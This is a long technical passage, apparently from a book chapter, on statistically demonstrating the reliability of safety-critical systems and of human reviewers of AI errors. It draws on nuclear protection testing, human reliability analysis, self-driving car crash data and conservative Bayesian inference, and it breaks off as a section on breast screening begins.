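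Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe a plan for a statistical test of a reactor's primary protection system using 5,000 simulated demands. If the system handled every demand without failure, the test would show a failure probability of 10^-3 with 99% confidence. Littlewood and Wright don't name the reactor, but Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, give the same figures for Sizewell B.

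Littlewood and Wright say that the utility volunteered the test and that licensing rested on qualitative arguments, whereas Bishop and Povyakalo say that the regulator required it. The earlier account, by Littlewood and Wright, is probably more reliable because one of them took part in the discussions. Littlewood's 2000 paper seems to say that Sizewell B's software went through 46,000 demands, enough to support the original 10^-4. Both of the more detailed accounts give 5,000, which fits the 10^-3 that the experts credited.

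### The cost of 46,050 demands

By the zero-failure formula, supporting 10^-4 with 99% confidence takes about 46,050 demands without a failure.

If the test allows one failure, a system that fails once in 10,000 demands must have no more than a 1% chance of showing either no failures or one:

0.9999^n + n × 0.0001 × 0.9999^(n−1) ≤ 0.01, which gives about 66,400 demands.

For 10^-3 the corresponding numbers are 4,603 and 6,636. A reactor that needed its protection system once a year would take 46,050 years to produce a run of 46,050 demands, so engineers have to simulate them.

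The simulation must reproduce how often each kind of demand occurs. In the test Littlewood and Wright describe, engineers first listed scenarios, such as a pipe break with loss of coolant. They then varied details within each scenario, such as the size and position of the break. Both steps used the probabilities expected in operation. May, Hughes and Lunn (1995), in *Reliability estimation from appropriate testing of plant protection software*, stress that a plant model must generate inputs with the right distribution, not just inputs that the plant could have produced.

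Someone must also decide whether each response was correct. This is unusually easy for a protection system because, as Bishop and Povyakalo point out, every simulated emergency should end with the reactor shutting down. There is no such simple standard for a pharmacist's decision about a dosing draft.

Published costs are rare. *Black Box Testing for Functional Safety* (Kuball, 2024) reports that the energy company EDF spent £50,000 to £70,000 testing relays that protect the motors of a reactor's gas circulators, with a target failure probability of 10^-2. The work took about two years, including delays from the pandemic. Specifying the tests took three to six months, and running and analysing them took about six more. If EDF used the 459 demands that 10^-2 requires at 99% confidence, each demand cost about £110 to £150. At that price, 46,050 demands would cost £5 million to £7 million. The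 true figure would probably be lower, since the cost of specifying a test does not rise in proportion to its length.

How long the tests take depends on the equipment. EDF also tested a detector that raises an alarm when strain in a structure changes too quickly, using more than 3,000 tests of about a minute each. At that speed, 46,050 demands would take about 32 days of continuous testing. Software that runs without its physical equipment can be tested much faster. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, describes a control program that handled 320 test cases a second on one processor core. At that rate, 46,050 cases would take less than two and a half minutes. Checking the answers took most of the time, and the program alone could process about a million cases a second.

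A human reviewer who spent five minutes on each of 46,050 AI errors would need about two years of full-time work.

### What should follow a failure

Long tests often reveal faults. EDF's strain detector failed to raise the alarm for some changes just beyond its threshold. The engineers traced this to an undocumented feature that rounded a time setting down to the nearest five seconds. They changed the configuration and ran a new set of tests, which produced no failures.

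Starting again from zero is the cautious policy that Littlewood, Popov and Strigini described for repaired software, but Littlewood and Wright showed that it can be too lenient. A failure early in a test suggests that the system is poor or the problem difficult, and a restart discards that information. Anyone who may restart indefinitely will also eventually pass. A system with a failure probability of 10^-3 has a 1% chance of passing a 4,603-demand test, but a 63% chance of passing at least once in 100 attempts if the engineers repeat the test without improving the system.

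Littlewood and Wright proposed keeping every demand and every failure in the count. They began with a prior spread evenly from 0 to 1 and compared two ways of stating the requirement. The first is a 99% probability that the failure probability is below 10^-3. The second is a 99% probability that the system will handle its next 46 demands without failing. They chose 46 so that testing under both requirements starts with the same 4,602 failure-free demands.

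| Failures so far | Total demands needed to bound the failure probability | Total demands needed to predict 46 successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,229 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 13,855 |
| 3 | 10,041 | 18,481 |

Suppose the system fails on demand 1,000 and the engineers repair it. To meet the first requirement, it must then complete 5,635 more demands without failing, about 1,000 more than a restart would require. If it instead fails on demand 4,602, it needs only 2,033 more, so the second test is shorter than the first. If it fails on demand 2,033, the remaining test is the same length as a restart.

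Under the second requirement, the next test is always longer than the one the system has just failed. Even if it fails on demand 4,602, it then needs 4,627 more successes. Littlewood and Wright preferred this version because operators want to know whether the system will work when they need it. A bound on the failure probability doesn't fully answer that question, because someone who is 99% confident that the probability is below 10^-3 still allows a 1% chance that it lies anywhere between 10^-3 and 1. For a target of 10^-4, a single failure would raise the total number of demands to about 66,400 under the first requirement and about 92,000 under the second.

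Both versions assume that the repair leaves the true failure probability unchanged. This is pessimistic when the repair works, but optimistic when it introduces a worse fault. Littlewood and Wright acknowledged this gap and did not try to model bad repairs. Similarly, a hospital that retrains a pharmacist after a miss should keep her earlier record in the count, and it can't be sure that the training helped.

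### Claims from operating history

A system already in use may have run for longer than any test could. IEC 61508, the international standard for the safety of electronic control and protection systems, has an annex on using this operating experience as evidence. The standard sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces the annex's figures for systems that act on demand.

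| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Failure-free demands, 99% confidence | Failure-free demands, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10^-2 to 10^-1 | 460 | 300 |
| SIL 2 | 10^-3 to 10^-2 | 4,600 | 3,000 |
| SIL 3 | 10^-4 to 10^-3 | 46,000 | 30,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10^-5 to 10^-4 | 460,000 | 300,000 |

The annex is non-binding guidance. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) write in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* that the standard recommends development methods for software at each level but never requires developers to demonstrate the software's reliability. They thought such demonstrations should be routine but knew of very few.

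Ladkin and Littlewood also thought the annex gave sparse and sometimes misleading advice. In a common scenario, a developer wants to use an existing operating system for a critical task and has logs of about 100 million hours without a relevant failure, which seems ample for SIL 3. But the operating system's behaviour depends on everything that has happened since start-up, so one trial is a whole run from start-up to shutdown, and the exact sequence of inputs in a run will almost never recur. The calculation is valid only if future inputs follow the same distribution as past ones, and they could not see how anyone would show this in practice.

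Small differences between the old application and the new one can matter a great deal. Some programs stop doing their normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches on a maintenance mode. If that combination never occurred in the old application but occasionally occurs in the new one, the old record will not show the resulting failures. In one case, developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on satellite navigation signals. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly.

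Daniels and Tudor go further and reject most statistical claims about software, mainly because a program's chance of success can change from one run to the next. They imagine a program that adds one to a stored counter each time it runs. After 65,535 correct runs, the counter returns to zero and the program fails. This program would complete a test of 46,050 demands without a failure.

The counter is a good argument against using raw operating hours, but it is weaker against a well-designed test of a protection system. Ladkin and Littlewood already require that nothing carry over from one trial to the next. Many protection systems meet this condition because they return to the same initial state after each demand, which would also reset the counter. Both sides therefore reject a long record if nobody has checked that the required conditions held, but they disagree about how often those conditions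 can be met.

Human reviewers routinely violate the condition. They get tired, learn, and come to trust an AI that has been right for weeks, so they may have been more watchful during an earlier run of catches than they are now. A reviewer's operating record also contains only the AI errors that someone eventually noticed, so errors the reviewer missed may never enter it.

Guidance from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the inspectorate's successor, calls for a nuclear safety case to rest on several kinds of evidence, or "legs", because computer-based systems are too complex for traditional reliability assessment. According to research published by ONR, no single method can estimate software reliability accurately. Statistical testing remains one of the legs. ONR (2024) inspected functional tests in Germany of the protection system for Hinkley Point C, a new power station in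 the west of England. Bishop and Povyakalo expected new stations to face targets that could be stricter than Sizewell B's.

### A second channel that may be perfect

A simple secondary system like Sizewell B's may offer another way to support a strong claim. Multiplying two channels' failure probabilities is usually unsafe, as Knight and Leveson's experiment showed. Bev Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby found a case in which multiplying two probabilities is justified, but it requires a second channel so simple that it might contain no faults.

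Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let pA be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and pB the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. Both channels can fail together only if B is imperfect, so

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = pA × pB.

The inequality is conservative because it assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. The multiplication is valid because B's perfection does not vary from demand to demand. The demand on which A fails may be exceptionally hard, but a channel without faults handles hard demands too. A's failure on a demand is therefore no evidence about whether B has a fault. In the terms used for a reviewer, q for channel B is at most pB, however hard the cases on which A fails.

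In an early version of the argument, Littlewood multiplied a pA of 10^-4 by a pB of 10^-2 to get a system failure probability of 10^-6. Showing a failure probability that low directly through testing, at 99% confidence, would take about 4.6 million failure-free demands.

The independence holds for the true values of pA and pB, but an assessor has only estimates, and the same mistake can spoil both. If the engineers misunderstood what the plant needs, A may fail and B may be faultless only with respect to the wrong specification. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains how they handled this. The assessor sets aside a probability C that some common cause defeats both channels, and the estimate becomes

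C + (1 − C) × PA × PB,

where PA and PB are the assessor's average estimates for the remaining cases. The chapter's example uses 10^-5 for C, the lowest figure that British nuclear practice lets anyone claim for common causes, and 10^-3 for each of the other two. The result is 1.1 × 10^-5, and C accounts for about nine-tenths of it. Making channel A ten times more reliable would lower the total only to 1.01 × 10^-5. These numbers are purely illustrative, since the claim limit is a rate per operating hour and the formula needs a probability per demand.

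PB is the harder estimate to defend. Engineers would support it with a formal proof that B meets its specification, but such proofs can be mistaken. The chapter argues that an assessor could still justify a value around 10^-3. Data can hardly confirm this, because even showing with 99% confidence that fewer than 1% of similarly developed channels are imperfect would require a random sample of 459 of them, all known to be free of faults. The estimate therefore rests on expert judgement, and Littlewood cited research showing that even physicists tend to be overconfident in their judgements.

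The argument looks strongest for narrow properties. In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, Burns and Littlewood apply it to one such property, whether a control system always produces its outputs on time. Engineers measure channel A's running times and use mathematical analysis to set an upper limit on channel B's. Burns and Littlewood argue that errors in the two estimates can also be independent, because the methods differ so much.

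A person cannot serve as channel B. Every reviewer will miss something eventually, so the probability of imperfection is 1. The bound is then pA × 1, the same as it would be without a reviewer. The reviewer may well reduce the risk, but an assessor must measure q to show by how much.

A small verified program might serve instead. Suppose a hospital adds a check that blocks any dose above a fixed maximum for that drug. If the AI drafts such an overdose once in 1,000 prescriptions and the check has a 1% chance of containing a fault, the probability that a prescription contains an overdose that gets through is at most one in 100,000, before any allowance for common causes. An error in the table of maximum doses would be one such cause. The check would not stop a dose that is below the maximum but wrong for the patient, so the pharmacist would still have to catch those errors.

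### What risk analysts assume about operators

Nuclear plants rely on people as well as automatic protection. After an accident, the control-room crew may have to start a backup pump and, if that fails, open a valve to relieve pressure. Risk analysts assign each action a human error probability. No utility can put a crew through 46,050 realistic emergencies, so analysts must estimate how much one error raises the probability of the next.

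A widely used method comes from Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (1983), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The analyst judges how closely two actions are linked from factors such as whether the same people perform them and how much time separates them. A formula then converts the second action's ordinary error probability, N, into its error probability given that the first action has failed.

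| Dependence | Formula | Result when N is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| zero | N | 0.1% |
| low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 5.1% |
| moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 14.4% |
| high | (1 + N)/2 | 50.05% |
| complete | 1 | 100% |

The last column corresponds to q, and N corresponds to h. Even "low" dependence makes the second error about 50 times more likely here, and it keeps q above 5% however small N is. The formulas are based on Swain and Guttmann's judgement rather than measured rates, but an analyst who uses them can't claim a very small q without first arguing that the actions are independent.

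Analysts can still reach tiny numbers by multiplying the probabilities of several errors they consider independent. Three errors at 1% each give one in a million. The NRC's *Good Practices for Implementing Human Reliability Analysis* (2005) suggests that the combined probability of all human errors in one accident sequence should not fall below about 10^-5, because analysts rarely model every way in which people can fail together. It gives a heart attack as an example. *Establishing Minimum Acceptable Values for Probabilities of Human Failure Events* (2010), from the US industry's research body, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), proposed a minimum of 10^-6 for sequences with very little dependence.

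A fixed minimum does not distinguish two hurried actions by one crew from two actions by different shifts many hours apart. If many sequences are assigned the minimum, it can also dominate the plant's calculated risk and hide the benefit of better training or procedures. The limits are guidance rather than law. A joint 2012 NRC and EPRI guide on fire risk lets analysts use values below 10^-5 if they have assessed dependence properly, and NRC reviewers have asked plants to justify each such value.

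A minimum on the failure rate an operator can claim also limits how much extra reviewers can strengthen a safety case. Two independent reviewers who each miss 0.3% of an AI's errors would both miss about nine errors in a million, which is just below the NRC's suggested minimum of 10^-5. Under that minimum, the operator could not claim a lower rate by adding three more reviewers.

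## Self-driving cars and the use of prior evidence

Engineers can simulate 46,050 reactor emergencies in weeks. The makers of self-driving cars also run simulations, but much of the public argument about the cars' safety relies on miles driven on real roads, where deaths are rare. In 2013 the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. By the zero-failure bound, the distance is 3 divided by 1.09 × 10^-8, or about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover it.

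That distance looked out of reach when Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) studied the problem in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had then driven a little over 20 million miles on public roads. By the end of June 2026, according to Waymo, its cars had driven 271 million miles with no human driver in five US metropolitan areas. They had added 50 million of those miles in three months, so they probably passed RAND's figure in early July.

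### What 271 million miles can show

Waymo compares the number of crashes its cars have been in, regardless of fault, with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The approximate counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages it publishes. The last column gives the range implied by a 95% interval for Waymo's count, treating the human benchmark as exact.

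| Outcome | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Range from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 1,025 | 185 | 82% | 79% to 84% |
| Crash with an airbag deployment | 435 | 78 | 82% | 78% to 86% |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Death, at the 2013 national rate | 3 | no separate figure | – | – |

Injury crashes are common enough that chance hardly matters, so the main doubt is whether the human benchmark is fair. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, Waymo applies a 32% correction to the human injury figures because people don't report every crash. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would still be roughly three-quarters. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* adds that the comparison leaves out freeways, that it rarely snows in the cities covered,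 and that Waymo cannot adjust for every difference, such as the time of day. Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the result may mostly show that automatic emergency braking works.

An independent study supports the direction of the result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the institute found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

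Clubic notes that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. Human drivers at the 2013 rate would have caused about three deaths over this distance. If Waymo's cars had been involved in none, the 95% bound would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the human rate. But *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes one death in the federal crash reports for June 2025 to May 2026. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell, and another car hit him and drove off. The human rate of 1.09 counts every road death regardless of fault, so a fair comparison should include this one. With one death, the bound rises to 1.75 per 100 million miles, and it would take about 435 million miles to bring it down to the human rate.

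The national rate also includes rural roads and freeways, so it is a poor benchmark for city driving. Even with a perfect benchmark, the count would be too small to support a strong conclusion, because a fleet exactly as dangerous as the average human driver would have one death or none over this distance about one time in five. RAND also calculated that a fleet 20% safer than human drivers would need to drive about 5 billion miles to demonstrate the difference. At 50 million miles a quarter, that would take 25 years.

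The large fall in injuries makes a lower death rate plausible but doesn't prove it, because a machine may have few ordinary crashes and still fail badly in some rare situation. Similarly, a hospital could know quite precisely how often its pharmacist misses minor dosing errors but know almost nothing about how often she misses lethal ones.

### Ordinary Bayesian updating

An assessor who cannot wait for billions of miles, or thousands of AI errors, may want credit for what she already knows. In ordinary Bayesian updating she revises her prior with the test data. Assessors often choose the prior from the beta family because the arithmetic is so simple. For a reviewer's conditional miss probability q, a Beta(α, β) prior has a density proportional to

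q^(α−1) × (1 − q)^(β−1).

A Beta(α, β) prior on the reviewer's miss rate is roughly equivalent to having already seen her miss α out of α + β errors. If she then misses r of n AI errors, the updated distribution is Beta(α + r, β + n − r).

Suppose a pharmacist catches all of 300 AI errors. Four assessors with different priors would reach these 95% upper bounds on q:

| Prior | Bound before the test | Bound after 300 catches |
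|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 99.4% | 0.64% |
| Beta(1, 1), uniform | 95% | 0.99% |
| Beta(1, 99) | 3.0% | 0.75% |
| Beta(1, 999) | 0.30% | 0.23% |

The last assessor reports the strongest bound, but the test contributed very little to it. She was already 95% sure that q was below 0.30%, and 300 catches only lowered that bound to 0.23%. A safety case that quotes 0.23% relies mainly on her prior. That prior counts for as much as 1,000 earlier AI errors with a single miss, so someone has to explain where that evidence came from.

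The first two priors are both meant to express ignorance, yet their bounds differ by a third. Winkler, Smith and Fryback showed in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that the choice among supposedly neutral priors can matter a great deal when the data contain no events. Shrinking both parameters of a symmetric beta prior towards zero can make the bound arbitrarily low. Most neutral priors are also implausible, since they give even odds that the failure probability exceeds 50%. Winkler and colleagues therefore recommended an informative prior that reflects what experts believe. After consulting medical experts, they used Beta(1, 999) for the false-positive rate of a screening test for newborn babies.

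Another example from Winkler and colleagues shows how much an informative prior can lower a risk bound. Radiologists inject patients with a contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of cases. A new agent has caused none in 167 patients, so the rule of three puts its risk below 1.8%. They supposed an assessor who expected a risk of 0.15% and was 95% sure that it was under 0.75%. The beta distribution that fits these beliefs is Beta(0.042, 27.96), which is equivalent to data from only 28 patients. Yet it lowers the bound after the trial to 0.11%, about one-sixteenth of the rule-of-three bound.

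The curve fitted to the two modest statements implies a probability of about two-thirds that the new agent harms fewer than one patient in a million. The assessor never said this and might well deny it. This probability results from the choice of a beta distribution, and it accounts for much of the low bound.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, uses only the statements an assessor can defend. It finds the prior that gives the claim the least support among all those compatible with these statements. An assessor who reports the resulting confidence therefore can't be accused of choosing a convenient prior.

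Let q be the probability that the reviewer misses an AI error. Suppose the assessor can defend only the statement that q is at most ε with probability θ. She wants to claim that q is at most b, where b is larger than ε. The reviewer then catches n AI errors without a miss, which has probability (1 − q)^n. The assessor's confidence in her claim is the updated probability that q is at most b.

To make this share as small as possible, a sceptic may place the prior probability anywhere that her statement allows.

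- The probability θ must lie between 0 and ε. Of all the values in that range, ε makes the clean record least likely, so a sceptic puts all of θ there.
- The remaining 1 − θ must lie above ε. Any of it placed between ε and b would support the claim, so a sceptic puts it all above b.
- Of all the values above b, those just above it make the clean record most likely. Placed there, the unfavourable part of the prior survives the test best.

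The worst prior therefore has only two points, and Bayes' rule gives the guaranteed confidence:

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n].

The two-point prior is a limiting case that the assessor's statement does not rule out, and using it does not require anyone to believe that q takes one of exactly two values. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) proved that it is the least favourable prior consistent with the statement and extended the result to tests with failures.

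Setting the confidence to 95% and solving for n gives

n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / ln[(1 − ε)/(1 − b)].

For a claim that q is at most 0.1%, with ε at 0.01%, the reviewer must catch the following number of AI errors without a miss:

| Prior confidence θ that q is at most 0.01% | AI errors needed |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 830 |
| 0.5 | 3,270 |
| 0.1 | 5,710 |

The zero-failure bound requires 2,995 errors for the same claim. Prior knowledge shortens the test only if θ is above about 0.56. Below that, this method requires more evidence than the classical one. The two methods define confidence differently, so neither number corrects the other.

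The saving at θ = 0.9 is smaller than it looks, because the assessor must already be 90% confident that the miss rate is no more than a tenth of the rate she wants to claim. To reach that confidence through testing alone, reviewers would have to catch about 23,000 AI errors without a miss. Littlewood and Strigini had found much the same for software, where a short test convinced only assessors who were nearly convinced already.

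The gap between ε and b matters as much as θ. With θ at 0.9, the reviewer needs about 1,490 catches if ε is 0.05%, and about 7,470 if it is 0.09%. If ε equals b, the two powers in the formula cancel and the guaranteed confidence is θ, however large n is. The sceptic can then hold that q is either exactly b or very slightly above it, and no record can distinguish the two. An assessor who is 90% sure that q is at most 0.1%, and can say nothing more precise, will still be only 90% sure after a million catches. If b is below ε, the guaranteed confidence is zero.

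A miss weakens the assessor's case more here than in classical statistics. Her statement allows q to be extremely small, so the sceptic can move the favourable part of the prior down towards zero. A reviewer with such a small q would almost never miss, so a single miss nearly rules that part out. Unless the assessor can also set a positive lower limit on q, no number of later catches will restore any guaranteed confidence. If she can argue that every human reviewer misses at least one error in 100,000, then in the example with θ at 0.9, one miss raises the number of AI errors required from 830 to about 5,400, more than the 4,740 that the classical method needs after one miss.

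### How much prior evidence saves for vehicles

Zhao and colleagues applied the formula to RAND's problem. They imagined a developer who aims for cars 100 times safer than human drivers but wants to claim only that they are as safe as human drivers. If the assessor is 90% confident before road testing that the developer has reached the goal, 69 million miles without a death are enough for 95% confidence in that claim, a quarter of RAND's figure. If she is only 10% confident, she needs 476 million.

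Zhao and colleagues argued that such confidence might come from the car's design. The car drives using machine learning, and nobody can yet prove that a learned system is correct. But many cars also have a simpler safety subsystem, which may only bring the vehicle to a safe stop, and engineers can verify it by conventional methods. The history of similar subsystems would then show how often this kind of verification had been right. They did not claim to have such a history, and they described the problem of justifying prior beliefs strong enough for vehicle safety as unsolved.

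Deaths quickly erase the advantage of prior evidence. Zhao and colleagues assumed that no car could achieve a rate below 10^-15 deaths per mile, since a tyre or an engine can always fail. With that limit, a single death raises the required distance from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. For a fleet with 43 deaths, showing a rate 20% below the human one takes about 5 billion miles with the classical method and 79 billion with the conservative one, even with θ at 0.9.

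During road tests, a safety driver sits at the wheel and takes over when the car errs. Companies in California report these takeovers, called disengagements. Zhao and colleagues fitted reliability growth models to 528 disengagements from 51 months of Waymo's tests and thought the resulting forecasts useful for planning. They warned against the popular shortcut of using such forecasts as evidence of safety, because the latest software update may have broken the trend and the models would not reflect this until the next failure. They also suspected that safety drivers become less able to step in as the car improves, because they trust it more and pay less attention.

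A safety driver is a human reviewer of an AI, and the number of times she takes over, like any count of catches, depends on both how many errors the AI makes and how many the reviewer misses. Fifty justified takeovers in a million miles could mean that the car made 50 errors and the driver caught them all, or that it made 100 and she missed half. The count alone therefore cannot show whether a decline comes from a fall in p, which is good, or a rise in q, which is bad.

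### What could justify such confidence in a reviewer

In the example above, θ is the probability that a pharmacist misses at most one AI error in 10,000. A pharmacy has no equivalent of the verified subsystem. The pharmacist's qualifications and training are good evidence that she is competent, but they don't distinguish a miss rate of one in 10,000 from one in 100. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, recommend that experts choose θ through a formal procedure that lets others audit their reasoning. They add that such a procedure cannot discover a uniquely correct value, and that an assessor should check how much the conclusion changes across the defensible values. In the pharmacy example, the required test grows from 830 errors to 5,710 as θ falls from 0.9 to 0.1.

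The records of other reviewers would be better evidence. If the assessor knew only that eight pharmacists had worked with similar AI systems and each had a q of at most 0.01%, the formula that Littlewood and Strigini applied to development methods would give a probability of 9/10 that a ninth pharmacist's q was also that low. But showing this for the first eight at 95% confidence takes about 30,000 AI errors each, or 240,000 in all, while testing the ninth directly takes 2,995.

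Prior confidence is much easier to defend when the claim is modest. An assessor might reasonably be 90% sure that an experienced pharmacist misses at most 1% of a certain kind of error. To claim that q is at most 10%, she would then need only 8 catches instead of 29. The difference hardly matters, since few hospitals would struggle to find another 21 errors. For reviewers, prior evidence tends to be less believable when the claim would take more errors to test.

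### A new version or a new city

A developer may change its software or enter a new city after its cars have driven many miles. In their 2020 paper, Zhao and colleagues asked how much of the old record still counts as evidence. They extended the assessor's prior with a probability φ that the failure rate in the new situation is no worse than in the old one. They assumed that the car had already driven the 69 million miles without a death.

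| Confidence φ that the new situation is no worse | Further miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 19 million |
| 0.8 | 170 million |

At φ = 0.8, the new situation requires more than twice as many miles as the old one did, because the assessor's strong belief about the design goal applied only to the old version. For the new version, she has only the weaker belief that it is no worse. If φ is no greater than 1 − θ, the method guarantees nothing. A very long clean record in the old situation can even raise the number of miles required, because the better the old version looks, the more room there is for the new one to be worse.

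Being confident that self-driving cars perform no worse in a new city requires separate evidence. According to Clubic, the insurance institute's study found that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes overall but 4% more in Austin. An excess that small may be due to chance, but it shows that an average over several cities can hide differences between them.

The same calculation applies to a reviewer who has done well on errors from another source. Here the old situation is errors that a tester planted, the new one is the AI's own errors, and φ is the confidence that q is no greater than the comparison miss rate h. Suppose θ is 0.9 for planted errors and the pharmacist has caught 830 of them. If φ is 0.99, she must also catch about 240 real AI errors to support a q of at most 0.1%. If φ is 0.8, she must catch about 2,190, which is only about 27% fewer than the 2,995 that direct testing takes.

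A φ of 0.99 would be hard to defend in the case of human reviewers. Car developers at least intend each version to be safer than the last, but nobody designs an AI's errors to be easy to spot. An update that improves the AI can still raise q.

### When a clean record stops helping

All these calculations assume that trials are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, let the assessor doubt this assumption. In their model, each trial has a failure probability x, but the probability of a failure immediately after another is λ. The trials are independent if λ equals x, and failures cluster if λ is larger. The assessor assigns a probability φ2 to such clustering.

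In the extreme case, λ is 1 and a system that starts well never fails during the test. The sceptic can then attribute a clean record of any length to a system with a failure probability just above b that happened to start in its good state. More successes do not weaken this explanation, but they slowly weaken the favourable one, because even a system with a failure probability of ε should fail eventually. Guaranteed confidence therefore rises at first and later falls.

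In their model, with θ at 0.9, ε at 0.01% and b at 0.1%, an assessor who puts the probability of clustering at 1% needs to see the pharmacist make about 1,010 catches, rather than 830, to be 95% confident. If the assessor puts that probability at 5%, her confidence never reaches 95%. It peaks at about 93% after some 2,200 catches and falls to 87% after 10,000.

Salako and Zhao give practical reasons why a longer clean record can weaken a claim. The test cases may be easier than real ones, or the method of judging the answers may overlook failures. Either problem produces a clean record whatever the true failure rate is, so a surprisingly long clean record makes it more likely that one of them is present. A further reason applies to human reviewers, since one who knows she is being tested may stay alert throughout the test and then lose concentration for weeks once she is back at work.

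If a system may have no faults at all, confidence levels off at about θ/(θ + φ2) as the clean record grows, instead of falling, because a perfect system never fails. With a 70% prior probability of perfection (θ), confidence still cannot reach 95% if the doubt about clustering (φ2) exceeds 3.7%. This exception does not apply to human reviewers, because none of them is perfect.

### Predicting the next errors

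A hospital may care less about a bound on q than about whether the pharmacist will catch the next few hundred errors. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, found the lowest probability of future success consistent with an assessor's prior beliefs. The assessor can state how likely the failure probability is to fall in each of several ranges, and the test can include failures. The prior that gives this lowest probability again puts all its weight on a few separate points, but they are not the same points as in the worst prior for a bound.

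For the pharmacist with θ at 0.9 and ε at 0.01%, the guaranteed probability that she catches the next 830 AI errors is 83% before any test. After she has caught 830 without a miss, the guaranteed probability that she catches another 830 is about 90%. An assessor with a uniform prior would put that probability at 50%, so most of the assurance again comes from the prior.

The worst prior depends on the claim, so an assessor cannot reuse it for a different one. Zhao and colleagues showed in 2020 that doing so gives overly optimistic results. Winkler and colleagues had met a similar problem in the newborn screening programme. The daughter of Smith, one of those colleagues, was the first baby to test positive, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three gives a cautiously high false-positive rate, which put her chance of having the disorder below 2%. With the Beta(1, 999) prior, her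 chance was 5.3%. The high rate was a cautious estimate for judging the test, but it risked understating the child's chance of having the disorder. Similarly, an upper bound on q is cautious for a hospital that relies on its pharmacist, but not for one that is deciding whether to replace her with software.

### Records that do not match the work

A prior can't correct for test cases that don't match real use, and Salako and Zhao's results assume that they do match. In their 2026 paper, Salako and Muhammad narrow the claim so that the data match the operation. They consider a monitor that either allows a self-driving car's planned move or intervenes, and they count only its decisions under one set of conditions, such as a dry urban junction in daylight at a certain speed with a certain software version. A pharmacy could likewise separate its records by drug class, shift and AI version, but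 each narrower claim would have less data to support it. If 3,000 AI errors fall evenly into ten such groups and the pharmacist catches them all, each group on its own supports only the claim that q is below 1%.

Some logs record that the monitor failed but not whether it intervened needlessly or allowed a dangerous move. Salako and Muhammad compared an assessor's guaranteed confidence with and without this detail. It made no difference when there were no failures, but it could matter greatly after a single one. In one example, an assessor who knew the type of failure needed about a thousand times as many further successes to regain her confidence as one who did not. If she could set a lower limit on the overall failure rate but not on the rate of each type, no number of successes was enough.

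The assessor who knows more is less confident because her prior allows for a monitor that almost never fails in one particular way. A failure of that type then removes most of the support for the monitor, but a log that lumps the types together doesn't show this. These examples are theoretical and use extreme targets, but a pharmacy's log has the same problem if it records misses without the kind of error the pharmacist missed. The figure of 5,400 AI errors calculated above for a reviewer with one miss doesn't account for the type of error, so it may be too low. When the types are unknown, Salako and Muhammad advise calculating the guaranteed confidence for every combination of types that could have produced the record and reporting the lowest.

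## Breast screening by radiologists with software

Breast screening programmes X-ray healthy women every few years to find cancers before they cause symptoms. A trained reader, usually a radiologist, examines each woman's images, called mammograms, and decides whether to recall her for further tests. Since 1998 readers have been able to use software that searches mammograms for signs of cancer.

The conditional miss probability q is easier to study in breast screening than in aviation, nuclear power or driving. Readers miss cancers often enough for a study of ordinary size to record many misses. The reader and the software judge the same image, so researchers can see whether both fail on the same cancer. A cancer that both missed tends to grow until a doctor diagnoses it, so researchers can find joint failures that might stay hidden in a pharmacy.

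Here p, q and h apply only to women who have cancer. The software fails when it does not mark the cancer, so h is the reader's miss rate on the cancers the software marked.

### A model of the reader and the software

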